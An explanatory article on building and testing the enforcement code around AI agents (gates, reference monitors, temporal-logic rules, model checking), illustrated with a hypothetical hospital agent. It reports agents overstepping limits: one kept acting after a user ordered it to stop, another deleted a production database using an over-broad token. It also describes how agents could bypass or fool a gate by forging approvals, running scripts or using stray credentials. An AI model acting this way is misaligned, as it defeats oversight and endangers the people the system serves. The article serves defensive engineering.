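# Testing the code that enforces an AI agent's commitments: scenarios, property-based tests, model checking and penetration tests

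## Commitments and the code that enforces them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal in several steps. The model only produces text. Ordinary software reads that text, turns parts of it into actions such as a database query, a payment or an e-mail, and passes the results back for the model's next step. The software can also refuse an action. For example, a programmer can write it to block any payment that a manager hasn't approved, whatever text the model produces.

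A commitment is a stated limit on what the system will do that its operator undertakes to keep, such as "no payment without approval". The enforcement code is all the ordinary software used to keep the commitment, including the function that allows or denies each action, the store of approvals, the stop switch, access checks, logs and network limits. Engineers can look for bugs in this code with scripted scenarios, property-based tests, model checking, proof and penetration tests, all of which are older than today's language models. Testers don't need to run the neural network, because they can pass any proposed action directly to the code.

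### From a proposed call to its effect

A hypothetical agent on a hospital ward has three tools: `read_record(patient)` fetches a patient's record, `order_drug(patient, drug, dose)` sends an order to the pharmacy, and `send_message(recipient, text)` sends a message. A clinician asks the agent to put patient 17 on amoxicillin.

The harness is the software between the model and the pharmacy. It passes information to the model and turns the model's output into actions. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a loop that mainstream harnesses share. The harness sets up instructions and tools, assembles the conversation so far, queries the model, routes the output to a final answer or a tool, collects the tool's result, and checks whether the conversation has grown too long. On the ward, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. It calls `order_drug` with patient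 17, amoxicillin and 500 mg as the arguments. In the harness that *Agentao* (2026) presents, each call also carries a stable identifier, so that the permission decision, the tool's output and the log entry all refer to the same request.

So far the model has only proposed a call, and the pharmacy has received nothing. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) explains why the proposal should be treated as an untrusted request. The model reads the user's instructions alongside files and command output that other people may have written, and such text can contain a prompt injection, which is wording meant to make the model follow an outsider's instructions. The harness in that paper therefore checks the call against authority stored outside the conversation and infers no permission from the call itself.

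The check happens in the gate, the function that allows or denies each proposed tool call before it runs. The call has no effect until the gate allows the order and the harness contacts the pharmacy. The pharmacy's reply then goes into the conversation, and the model continues from there. If the gate denies the order, the model gets a refusal instead. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists other steps a harness may take: validate arguments or ask a human before the call, and clean up the output, store the record or update the agent's memory afterwards.

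The gate is a small part of the agent harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides a harness into eight components: planning; context and memory; the interfaces to tools; standing instructions; the sandbox, which limits the files, networks and processes that the agent's code can reach; the permission model; checks and logs; and the runtime, which handles retries, timeouts and checkpoints. The paper lists the sandbox and the permission model separately because each can fail while the other works. For example, a process inside an intact sandbox can still delete something it had no permission to delete.

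Products differ widely in how much enforcement code they include. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and found five with no built-in sandbox. OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, has four layers: written rules, hooks for external checks, a second model that reviews commands, and an operating-system sandbox. Its rule files can include examples of commands that a rule must and must not match, and Codex checks the rule against them when it loads the file.

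### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

An operator can try to keep a commitment by training the model to respect it or by writing it into the model's prompt. Either way, the commitment is kept only if the model's output complies with it. Gertler and colleagues class standing instructions as context given to the model, and say that a mandatory check needs controls outside the model's discretion.

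Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her inbox and asked it to suggest deletions but "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, which Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog. The inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which a harness replaces a long conversation with a summary to fit the model's limits, and the instruction was lost. Yue typed "Do not do that" and, two minutes later, "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1542*, based on her report. Both her approval rule and her order to stop were only text in a conversation. Seven of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied compact conversations by summarizing them.

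*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a written policy helps by giving Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to make it break a rule, such as a transfer above a set limit. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent carried out a violating call in over 98% of these episodes. With the policy, the share fell to 13–15%, but the agent also refused about 9% of harmless requests. The violation rates do not predict how often ordinary users would see a violation, because they come only from requests designed to cause one. Still, a written policy that fails in roughly one in seven such episodes is a poor basis for a commitment.

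Sometimes the model lacks the facts it needs to comply. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new colleague. One of the three files is open only to human resources and management, but nothing the agent can see shows this. Each of five models committed a violation in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases of this general kind. Enforcement code can look up the missing metadata before it allows an action. Wu and Gong's checker did so and judged about 93% of the runs correctly, compared with 69% for a filter that reads only content.

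The effect is larger when code can compute the rule. *SOCpilot* (2026) examined models that propose responses to security incidents. Models from two providers broke approval rules at different rates under identical policy text, and the rates fell close to zero after a deterministic check was added. This result is expected of a correct filter and gives no assurance about one with a bug. The other two kinds of rule in the study never applied.

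*Tether* (2026) notes that many production harnesses add a second language model to judge commands before they run. This helps, but the reviewer is itself a neural network. A guard model that Shang and colleagues trained for this purpose still let a violating call through in about 8% of threat episodes. The software around the reviewer, however, is part of the enforcement code. Barbaste and colleagues report that Codex treats a timeout or a malformed verdict from the reviewing model as a refusal.

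### The reference monitor

The idea of a small mechanism that allows or denies each access comes from operating systems. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them would write programs to attack it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building on the concept of a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The report sets three requirements for any implementation.

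- The system must always invoke it. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same demands.
- Nobody can tamper with it. A user who can alter the check can remove it.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing. Anderson's second volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), equates this with being small enough to prove correct.

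Anderson applied the demands to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell machines. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it lifted that limit for most of the time the operating system was working on the user's behalf, so some accesses went unchecked. If the whole operating system is counted as the monitor, the monitor has 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

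For an agent, constant invocation means that the model can act on the world only through the gate. *Kairos* (2026) argues that monitors placed where the harness dispatches tools see only the actions that an agent declares, and puts its own monitor at the level of input and output instead. A single shell call, for example, can read, copy and upload files; *Tether* traces the underlying system calls to find out what a command does. A stray credential can also let an agent bypass the gate. According to the founder's account in Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS used an access token that was meant for a narrow purpose but carried broad permissions. One call deleted a database and its backups, and no confirmation was required.

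A coding agent could tamper with its harness because the agent edits files and the harness keeps its settings in files. Codex makes its own configuration folder read-only, even inside directories where the agent may write. Two of the harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues read exceed half a million lines each, which is too much code to verify, so the part that decides what the agent may do has to be separable from the rest. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) put this part in a core written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove statements about their code. They still have to trust the surrounding Python code, which translates policies and carries messages.

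### The ward's commitments and its gate

The operator of the hospital agent makes three commitments.

- Commitment A: the system sends an order only if a clinician approved exactly that patient, drug and dose, and each approval serves once.
- Commitment B: after a clinician presses stop, the system sends no order.
- Commitment C: one patient's data never appears in another patient's session or reaches anyone outside the care team.

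Clinicians give approvals and press stop on a separate screen that the model cannot operate. A session is one conversation about one patient. Commitment A does not guarantee that the drug is the right one. Shivakumar and colleagues set the same limit for their system, in which an approval covers one exact call and can be used only once. Their monitor can establish that an approval exists, but not whether the reviewer judged well. Commitment C sets a data boundary, a line that specified data must not cross. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Agent Safety Testing* includes a similar example, a healthcare agent that must respect permission levels, resist prompts for other patients' data and log every query.

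The gate looks like this:

```
gate(call, session):
    if call.tool == "read_record":
        return ALLOW if call.patient == session.patient else DENY
    if call.tool == "send_message":
        return ALLOW if call.recipient in care_team(session.patient) else DENY
    if call.tool == "order_drug":
        if stop_pressed(): return DENY
        approval = find_approval(call.patient, call.drug, call.dose)
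        return ALLOW if approval and not approval.used else DENY
    return DENY
```

The function `care_team` returns the staff who treat a patient, `stop_pressed` reads the stop switch, and `find_approval` searches the store of approvals. When the gate returns ALLOW, the harness runs the tool, and after an order it marks the approval as used. This invented system's enforcement code contains four planted bugs.

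### Terms for testing the gate

| Term | Meaning | Instance on the ward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision logic | The part of the enforcement code that computes allow or deny from the proposed call and the recorded state | The lines that look up an approval and answer ALLOW or DENY |
| Trace | The ordered record of calls, results, approvals and other events in one run | Approval for patient 17, order sent, stop pressed, second order denied |
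| Invariant | A statement that must hold in every state the system can reach | The number of orders sent never exceeds the number of approvals given |
| Safety property | A statement that something bad never happens | No order goes out after a clinician presses stop |
| Liveness property | A statement that something good eventually happens | An approved order eventually goes out unless a clinician presses stop |
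| Oracle | The rule or program that decides whether a test run passed | A script that fails the run if the trace shows a message to someone outside the care team |
| Fail-closed | Denying the action when a check errors or information is missing | The approval store does not answer, so the gate denies the order |

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models decision logic as a monitor, a triple (μ₀, *mdecide*, *mnext*). μ₀ is the initial state. *mdecide* takes the current state, a tool and its arguments, and returns a response and a new state. *mnext* updates the state after each step the agent takes, for instance to withdraw a tool once the agent has read untrusted text. The ward's state would hold the approvals, a record of which have been used, and the position of the stop switch. In this form, the logic always gives the same answer for the same state and call, so a tester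 can reproduce any failure.

A finite trace is enough to show that a safety property has been broken. For Commitment B, one order after the stop is enough. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) therefore judge an agent's plan by the finite trace it produces, with the property written in a logic that can express the order in which events happen. No finite trace can refute a liveness property, because the good event might still happen. Liveness properties still matter, because a gate that denied every call would keep all three commitments but be useless to the ward. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

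An oracle can be a simple program. The one Shang and colleagues use compares, for example, the amount of a proposed transfer with the policy's limit and labels the call compliant or violating. It can only check calls against rules that someone has already encoded.

Four methods can test this code. In a scripted end-to-end scenario, a scripted model replaces the real one and proposes a fixed list of calls, including forbidden ones. The test runs the whole system and checks what reaches the tools. A property-based test generates many inputs or call sequences to find a counterexample, a case that breaks a stated property. Model checking explores every state that a simplified description of the decision logic can reach and, if it finds a violation, returns the steps that lead to it. In a penetration test, people or programs attack the running system and try to get data across a boundary that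 should contain it.

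## Why the enforcement code can be checked apart from the neural network

What testers find out about the ward's gate without a language model matters only if it still holds once a real model is proposing the calls. The case that it does has three premises:

- Premise 1: every consequential action passes through the gate. On the ward, no order reaches the pharmacy unless the gate has returned ALLOW for it.
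- Premise 2: the facts that the gate reads are true, and the model cannot set them. The store contains an approval only if a clinician gave it.
- Premise 3: the gate denies every call that would break the commitment.
- Conclusion: the commitment holds whatever the model proposes.

The proof is by induction on the steps of a run. Before the first call, the system has sent nothing, so Commitment A (no order without a matching approval) holds. Suppose it still holds after some number of steps, and the model proposes another order. If the gate denies the order, the pharmacy receives nothing. If the gate allows it, the order fits the commitment according to the facts the gate read (Premise 3), and those facts are true (Premise 2). Nothing else can have sent an order in the meantime (Premise 1). The commitment therefore holds after this step too, and so after every step.

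The proof does not depend on how the model chooses its calls, so it still holds if the model is badly trained, manipulated by a prompt injection or replaced with a newer version. Shivakumar and colleagues likewise want their monitor to block calls that violate the policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

The argument covers only safety properties. It can't show that an approved order ever goes out, because the model might never propose it. When a commitment fails, at least one premise must be false, which narrows the search for the cause. Premise 3 concerns a small piece of deterministic code that testers can examine on its own. The other two concern networks, credentials and databases, so someone has to check them in the deployed system.

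### Actions that bypass the gate

The effects of the ward's three tools are clear from their arguments. Suppose a developer adds a fourth, `run_script`, so that the agent can draw charts of blood results, and changes the gate to allow it. A script could connect to the pharmacy's server and place an order, but the gate would receive only a request to run a script. *Tether* raises this problem for agents that work in a terminal, because earlier monitors rely on structured calls whose meaning is known, and the meaning of a terminal command is often unclear.

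One answer is to offer only tools with known effects and to close every other route. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes an enforcement layer called ARM that is the only link between the model's client and the tool server. ARM runs in a separate process, and every tool call goes through its evaluation function. The paper claims complete mediation, provided the deployment contains no alternative path. If an administrator later makes the tool server reachable from somewhere else, the guarantee no longer holds, even if ARM's code hasn't changed.

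Another answer is to check actions at a lower level. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, which are a running program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or a connection. It evaluates each call before the operating system executes it, so it could stop the script's connection to the pharmacy even though the gate had allowed the script. *Tether* lets a command run in a temporary layer, then keeps the file changes and forwards the network requests only if the policy permits every action so far.

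A low-level monitor, however, has less information than the gate. It receives a connection and some data, while the gate receives a patient, a drug and a dose. *Kairos* acknowledges that authorization often depends on where data came from, which its monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block an action must therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. It would be simpler for the ward to keep the gate for orders and give scripts no network access.

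*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* requires a monitor that decides one request at a time, so a harness that issues calls in parallel must first put them in some order. The formal results of Shivakumar and colleagues also assume one call at a time. A proof or test that relies on this assumption doesn't cover a harness that handles two calls at once.

### False records and forged approvals

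If the agent's credentials allow it to write to the store of approvals, the model can add an approval and then propose the matching order. The pharmacy will then receive an order that no clinician approved, even though the gate's code works as intended. Shivakumar and colleagues prevent this by letting their agent request that a call be executed but not change the policy, register trusted values or issue approvals. On the ward, a tester would look for any tool or credential the agent can use to write to the store.

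Sources that outsiders can write to need the same care. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* treats an input as trusted only if an attacker cannot write to its source. Its example of a source that fails this condition is a calendar that accepts outside invitations.

A record can also be false without any action by the agent. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a compromised directory that returns the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule. On the ward, `care_team` might still list a nurse who left last month. The gate would allow a message to her about patient 17, breaking Commitment C, and no test of the gate's code would reveal the mistake.

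Comparing a record with independent evidence can reveal errors in it. *ConfGuard* (2026) does this for agents that plan machine maintenance. Its monitor compares a value with a calibrated physical model of the machine, whereas most monitors check where the value came from and which tool may receive it. An operator can run both kinds of check, since they reject different calls. A physical model can't check a staff directory, but the hospital could compare the directory with the duty roster, which would catch some stale entries. Premise 2 would still be uncertain, so the guarantee should be only that, if the directory is right, the gate allows no message to anyone outside the care team.

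### Rules that are wrong or incomplete

Suppose the hospital decides that the agent must not order opioids, but nobody adds this rule to the gate. The gate will allow an opioid order once a clinician approves it. Shivakumar and colleagues point out that a monitor can't enforce a rule that is missing from its policy, although an independent oracle for the task may expose the gap. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, make a similar point about deterministic checks in general: determinism "buys repeatability, not correctness". A check passes any error that its condition doesn't cover.

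Repeatability is still useful, because after a repair the tester can rerun the failing case and confirm that it now passes. Scenarios, property-based tests, model checking and proof all check the gate against a stated property. They can't show whether that property matches what the operator meant, which depends on how carefully someone wrote it.

### Harm that no gate on calls can stop

A patient can still be harmed when all three premises are true. Suppose a clinician asks whether patient 17 can take amoxicillin, and the agent answers yes although the record shows a penicillin allergy. The clinician approves the order and the gate allows it. Commitment A holds throughout, but the harm came from the agent's answer, which the clinician believed, and the gate checks only calls.

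A permitted call can do harm too. The gate allows any message to the care team, including one with a false blood pressure reading. In *SOCpilot*, the study of models that draft responses to security incidents, the models' plans contained 90 proposals to block a network address where the analysts' recorded work had none. The rule checker let these pass because the action needed no approval and no rule covered it. The plans also left out 515 resets of administrator credentials that the analysts' records included, and a gate that only denies calls can't add missing ones.

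An operator can extend the rules, for example by denying any order that conflicts with a recorded allergy. But each new rule covers only a harm that someone foresaw and found a way to check for in code.

### Fixed rules and model judges

Where nobody can write a rule, a second language model can judge each call and take its meaning into account. Premise 3 would then hold only if every verdict were right, and no test of ordinary code can establish that.

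*SOCpilot* uses a rule engine because it gives the same answer for the same plan and records which rules the plan breaks. Policy text in a prompt leaves no repeatable record of how a decision was made, and its effect can change when the provider updates the model. A judging model returns a structured verdict, but the verdict may be different next time, which makes runs hard to compare and the verdict hard to audit. The paper's reasons are plausible, but the study didn't run a judging model alongside the rule engine to test them.

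The study measured the effect of policy text by collecting 800 plans for 200 real incidents from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with the rules in the prompt for half of the plans. Adding the rules lowered the share of GPT-5.2's plans that contained a violation from 54% to 47%, but raised Claude's from 36% to 87%, and the study doesn't establish why. The rule engine changed 56% of all plans and removed 466 actions that lacked approval, 431 of which were proposals to restore a machine. No plan lost a step that also appeared in the analysts' recorded work. The analysts had no violations, but that comparison is less informative than it seems because the study had no approval logs and inferred the analysts' approvals from its own mapping of tasks to actions.

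Afoud and Wu separated deterministic checks from checks by a model judge. In a pilot of 47 runs on five multi-step questions, the deterministic checks produced eight of the nine corrections. The judge was the same small model that had written the answers, and it reviewed only work that had already passed the deterministic checks, so the pilot provides little evidence about a stronger judge. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small Python checks on tool arguments and database state can raise task success as well as compliance. Some of the actions they blocked would have silently corrupted the database and made the task unrecoverable.

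Operators can combine coded rules with a judging model, but the order of authority matters. In ARM, a call goes ahead only if every layer passes it. A judging model added under this rule could block more calls but could never overturn a denial by the code, so testers' findings about the coded rules would still hold. *AgentBouncer* gives its judging model more power, letting it decide requests that the preset rules don't cover. A cache reuses those decisions for the rest of the run. The model can also extend an approval to everything under a higher-level resource, such as a parent folder, so one mistaken approval could expose much more than the requested file.

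### Verified decisions in satellites, robots and cars

Checking decisions separately from the rest of a system predates language-model agents. Engineers of autonomous machines often keep the program that makes discrete choices apart from the control systems that steer motors and thrusters. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues verified such programs for a rescue robot, a group of satellites and a car's cruise control. Each agent is a readable program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and contains no language model.

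A safety claim about the whole machine has the form

□¬bad

where □ means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not". In words, nothing bad ever happens. To prove it, one would need an accurate model of the physical world, and the assumptions in such a model are easily buried where its users never see them. Dennis and colleagues replace the claim with

□**B**<sub>agent</sub> ¬bad

where **B**<sub>agent</sub> means "the agent believes that". They paraphrase this as the agent never believing that something bad happens. Read literally the formula is slightly stronger, since the agent must believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. Either way, the claim now concerns the program's decisions and not their effects in the world.

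Their method has five steps:

1. Write or model the agent's behaviour, and describe its inputs and outputs.
2. Model-check the agent in a deliberately crude environment that can deliver any combination of the inputs, to establish some property φ.
3. Where assumptions about the real environment are available, state them as logical formulas and derive further properties from them.
4. Return to step 1 if the agent changes, and to step 3 if knowledge of the environment improves.
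5. For systems of several agents, check each agent separately and combine the results by deduction.

The second step replaces the physical world with incoming perceptions. The researchers work out from the code which perceptions the agent can receive, and the model checker tries every combination of them. For the rescue robot, the sensor either reports a person in the current square or doesn't. The checker confirmed that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. Proving the stronger claim that the robot will actually find the person requires three more assumptions: the sensors are accurate, the motors work and the person stays still. The proof fails without the last assumption.

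The satellite program gives a better idea of the effort. Each satellite had to take its position in a formation using three thrusters (x, y and z), each with two fuel lines. If one line broke, the program could switch to the other. The team had already tested the software in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that caused hardware failures, and on physical models in a laboratory. They then ran the model checker on a laptop.

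| Failures allowed | Property confirmed | States | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | If planning and execution succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| Thruster x may break | The same, provided that switching fuel lines always repairs x | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any thruster may break | If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

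The checker found errors that the earlier tests had missed. For example, the program had no plan for a report of a broken thruster that arrived after it had aborted the manoeuvre, or for a report that a repaired thruster had failed again. The programmers added plans for these cases. The growth in the number of states limits what the method can check. For the stronger property in the second row, the team left out failures of y and z because including them made the problem too large.

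Cruise control comes closest to a gate. Dennis and colleagues proved

□(**A**<sub>car</sub> accelerate → **B**<sub>car</sub> safe)

which means that whenever the car's program accelerates, it believes that the distance to the car ahead is safe. A separate proof by other researchers covers the physics, and the result takes for granted that the system calculates "safe" correctly. The ward's Commitment A has the same shape: whenever the system sends an order, the store contains a matching approval. Premise 2 corresponds to the assumption about "safe".

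The verified program in the satellite or the car chooses the actions, so the researchers could also prove that it eventually pursues its goal. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, recommend the same division for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. In their design, a readable, verifiable program makes the executive decisions, and neural networks do narrow jobs such as classifying images. In a language-model agent, by contrast, the neural network chooses the actions and the verifiable program, the gate, can only veto them. A proof about the gate therefore shows what the agent will not do, but not whether it will do anything useful. A tester of the gate can treat the model's proposals like the satellite's perceptions, as inputs that can arrive in any combination.

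### Checking the network as well

Some researchers include the network in the check. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) do so in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, using Storm, a decade-old probabilistic model checker (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*). The user supplies a Markov decision process, which lists the environment's states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state. The researchers' tool describes the starting state to the language model in a prompt and reads an action from the reply. It then adds the states that action can lead to and repeats the query for each. When there are no new states to add, Storm computes the probability of a bad outcome across all the states reached, whereas a simulation would only estimate it from samples.

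In one test, five small open models each had to cross a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it, where a move went in the intended direction only a third of the time. Four of them fell into the water with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth never fell in, but it could never reach the goal either, because it reached only four states and the shortest route covers seven squares.

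The method requires someone to know the environment completely and write it down. The model must have no memory and choose its action from the current state alone. With random seeds fixed, it must also give the same reply to the same prompt. The largest case that finished, a simplified stock market, had 691 states and took about 11 minutes. Another model had not finished the same task after five hours. Gross and colleagues attribute most of the time to running the language models, which faster hardware would speed up.

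The other demands are harder to meet on the ward. The agent's next call depends on the whole conversation, and nobody can list the probabilities of what a clinician will type next. The result would also apply to only one model with one prompt, so the hospital would have to repeat the work after every update. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies the same family of techniques to the text that a model generates, so the network is part of what is being tested there too.

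Probabilistic checking offers an exact way to state why the network can be left out. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) compares policies written by language models with the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. In the ward example, a policy is any way of choosing calls. If the highest probability of an unapproved order over all policies is zero, then no model connected to this gate can cause one, even a model that remembers the entire conversation. The individual probabilities then don't matter, because the claim is that no sequence of proposals leads to an unapproved order. A model checker can test this claim on a description of the gate and its records without querying a language model.

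## Turning a commitment into a property that a program can check

A program cannot test "no order without a matching approval" until someone defines what counts as an order, an approval and a match. These definitions have to refer to events that the system records, because the program checks a run by its trace.

### Commitment A as a formula

Let x stand for one combination of patient, drug and dose. The event approve(x) occurs when a clinician approves x on the separate screen, order(x) occurs when the system sends x to the pharmacy, and stop occurs when a clinician presses stop. Each step of the trace contains one event.

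Temporal logic, the branch of logic that deals with order in time, has operators for describing the past. Take any statements φ and ψ that are true or false at each step:

- *previously* φ is true at a step if φ was true one step earlier. It is false at the first step.
- *once* φ is true if φ is true now or was true at any earlier step.
- φ *since* ψ is true if ψ is true now or was true at some earlier step, and φ has been true at every step after that one, including the present step.

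Commitment A requires an approval for each order, which suggests the rule

□(order(x) → *once* approve(x))

for every x, where □ means "at every step". This rule blocks an order for 5 g if the clinician approved 500 mg. However, an approval stays in the past for good, so a single one would permit any number of orders, while the commitment lets each approval serve once. The rule should ask for an approval that no order has used yet:

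¬order(x) *since* approve(x)

If this simply replaces *once* approve(x), the rule denies every order. At the step when an order goes out, order(x) is true, so ¬order(x) is false at that same step and the condition fails. The unused approval has to exist just before the order:

□(order(x) → *previously* (¬order(x) *since* approve(x)))

For patient 17 and 500 mg of amoxicillin, the rule works like this:

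| Step | What happens | Verdict | Unused approval afterwards? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A clinician approves the order | | Yes |
| 2 | The agent proposes the order | Allow, because step 1 left an unused approval | No |
| 3 | The agent proposes the same order again | Deny, because step 2 left none | No |
| 4 | A clinician approves the order again | | Yes |
| 5 | The agent proposes the order | Allow | No |

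The gate does not have to reread the whole trace for each call. The value of φ *since* ψ at step i depends only on the current event and the value one step earlier:

(φ *since* ψ)<sub>i</sub> = ψ<sub>i</sub> ∨ (φ<sub>i</sub> ∧ (φ *since* ψ)<sub>i−1</sub>)

One stored bit for each x is therefore enough. An approval sets the bit and an order clears it. The ward's gate stores this bit inverted in the field `approval.used`, which is false after an approval and true after an order.

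### Commitment B and the questions the English leaves open

Commitment B, that the system sends no order after a clinician presses stop, becomes

□(order(x) → ¬*once* stop)

Taken literally, one press ends all ordering for every patient, permanently. If the hospital wants clinicians to be able to restart the agent, it needs a resume event and a different rule:

□(order(x) → ¬(¬resume *since* stop))

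The part in brackets is true when someone has pressed stop and nobody has pressed resume since. The hospital also has to decide whether an approval given before the stop remains valid after the resume. Under the formula for Commitment A it does, which may surprise a clinician who pressed stop because the approval was a mistake.

Another question is whether one approval can cover a batch. Suppose a clinician looks at a list of three drugs and presses approve once. The formula can stay as it is if the approval screen records an event for each drug, but it has to change if the screen records one event for the whole list.

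The choice of property can greatly change the measured rate of violations. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often an agent broke an airline's rules in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The airline's policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any change to a booking. The researchers scored the same recordings under two readings of this rule. If each change needed its own "yes", 66.3% of the agent's changes broke the policy, compared with 36.8% if one "yes" covered all the changes the agent had announced.

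Other details need a decision too:

- **Repeated approvals.** If a clinician approves the same order twice before anything goes out, the formula allows only one order, because a single bit can't count. If the patient needs both doses, each approval should have its own number, and each order should state the number it uses.
- **Failed orders.** An attempt could use up the approval, or only a success could. Yu and colleagues chose the attempt. In one of their runs a booking failed because of a formatting error, the gate blocked the retry, and the agent handed the customer to a human. The alternative risks a duplicate if the first order did arrive and only the reply was lost.
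- **Expiry.** Neither formula contains a time limit, so last month's unused approval still permits an order today.
- **Matching.** The gate may treat 500 mg and 0.5 g as different doses unless someone defines them as equal.
- **The moment of sending.** Commitment B forbids sending an order after stop. The trace must therefore record when the order leaves for the pharmacy, and the time at which the gate said ALLOW is no substitute.

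### Rules about order in Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, a system with a rule language for properties of this kind. The language has five main constructs. *Forall* restricts the arguments of every call to a tool, and *Exists* requires at least one call with certain arguments. When a given call occurs, *Before* requires another call earlier and *After* requires one later. *Seq* requires two calls to occur in a given order. Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and the current contents of a database. One of their rules lets an agent read a shop order only if it has already looked up the customer by e-mail, the lookup succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer.

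On the ward, a *Before* rule for orders would translate into

∀t (order(x) at t → ∃t′ < t (approve(x) at t′))

Like the first attempt at Commitment A, this would let one approval permit many orders. If approvals were numbered, a second rule could prevent that by forbidding any *Seq* of two orders that use the same number.

Agent-C enforces its rules while the model is producing a call. It adds the proposed call to the trace and turns the trace and the rules into one logical formula. Z3, a program that decides whether a formula can be true, then checks whether the trace can continue in a way that satisfies every rule. If Z3 finds no such continuation, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. Agent-C can return an open-weight model to the point where it chose the tool, but it has to resend the prompt to a model it reaches through a company's API. A call goes ahead only if Z3 finds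 that the formula can be true, so the design is fail-closed and a timeout blocks the call.

The researchers tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks in which the agent followed the policy and the percentage in which it also completed the task.

| Agent | Setting | Followed policy, without → with Agent-C | Followed policy and completed task |
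| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Shop | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |

They also wrote 17 shop tasks in which the user pursues a forbidden goal, such as reading a stranger's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful task in 29.4% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

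The gains in completed tasks are the more informative result, since any correct filter scores 100% on the rules it enforces. To handle consent in Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which records the user's approval in the trace. If the model can call this tool like any other, it can forge an approval. The ward's separate approval screen prevents this.

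### What a gate can and cannot enforce

An *After* rule might require an agent that opens a file to close it later. Agent-C can't reject the opening or any of the calls that follow, because the agent may still close the file. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the session in an error state, which reports the breach but leaves the file open.

Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that the difficulty is general. He considered monitors that watch a single run and can only halt it. Such a monitor has to decide from the events so far. If it halts a run that later events could have made acceptable, it has stopped a run that the policy allows. If it waits until a violation is certain, it can act only on violations that show up after finitely many steps and that nothing later can repair, which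 are exactly the violations of safety properties. Such a monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties.

Such a monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. "Every approved order goes out within an hour" is a safety property, because a trace that runs past the hour without the order going out is enough to show a violation. But the monitor can't prevent that violation by halting the agent, since the hour will still pass without the order going out.

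A monitor can do more if it can change what happens. In *Edit Automata* (2005), Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors that can suppress single actions and insert new ones. The ward's gate already suppresses actions, since it denies one call and lets the run continue. A monitor that can do both can hold actions back until the run becomes acceptable. Suppose the hospital requires a message to the pharmacist after every opioid order. The gate could hold the order until the agent writes the message, then release both. This works only if the agent can write the message without the pharmacy's reply to the order. If the wording is fixed, the monitor could also send the message itself.

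A monitor cannot enforce some commitments. Enforcing "The agent answers every question from a clinician" would require the monitor to write any missing answer itself. "Patient 16's data has no influence on what the agent writes about patient 17" compares the real run with one in which patient 16's data was different, and a monitor can observe only the real one. A gate can still block messages that contain patient 16's name.

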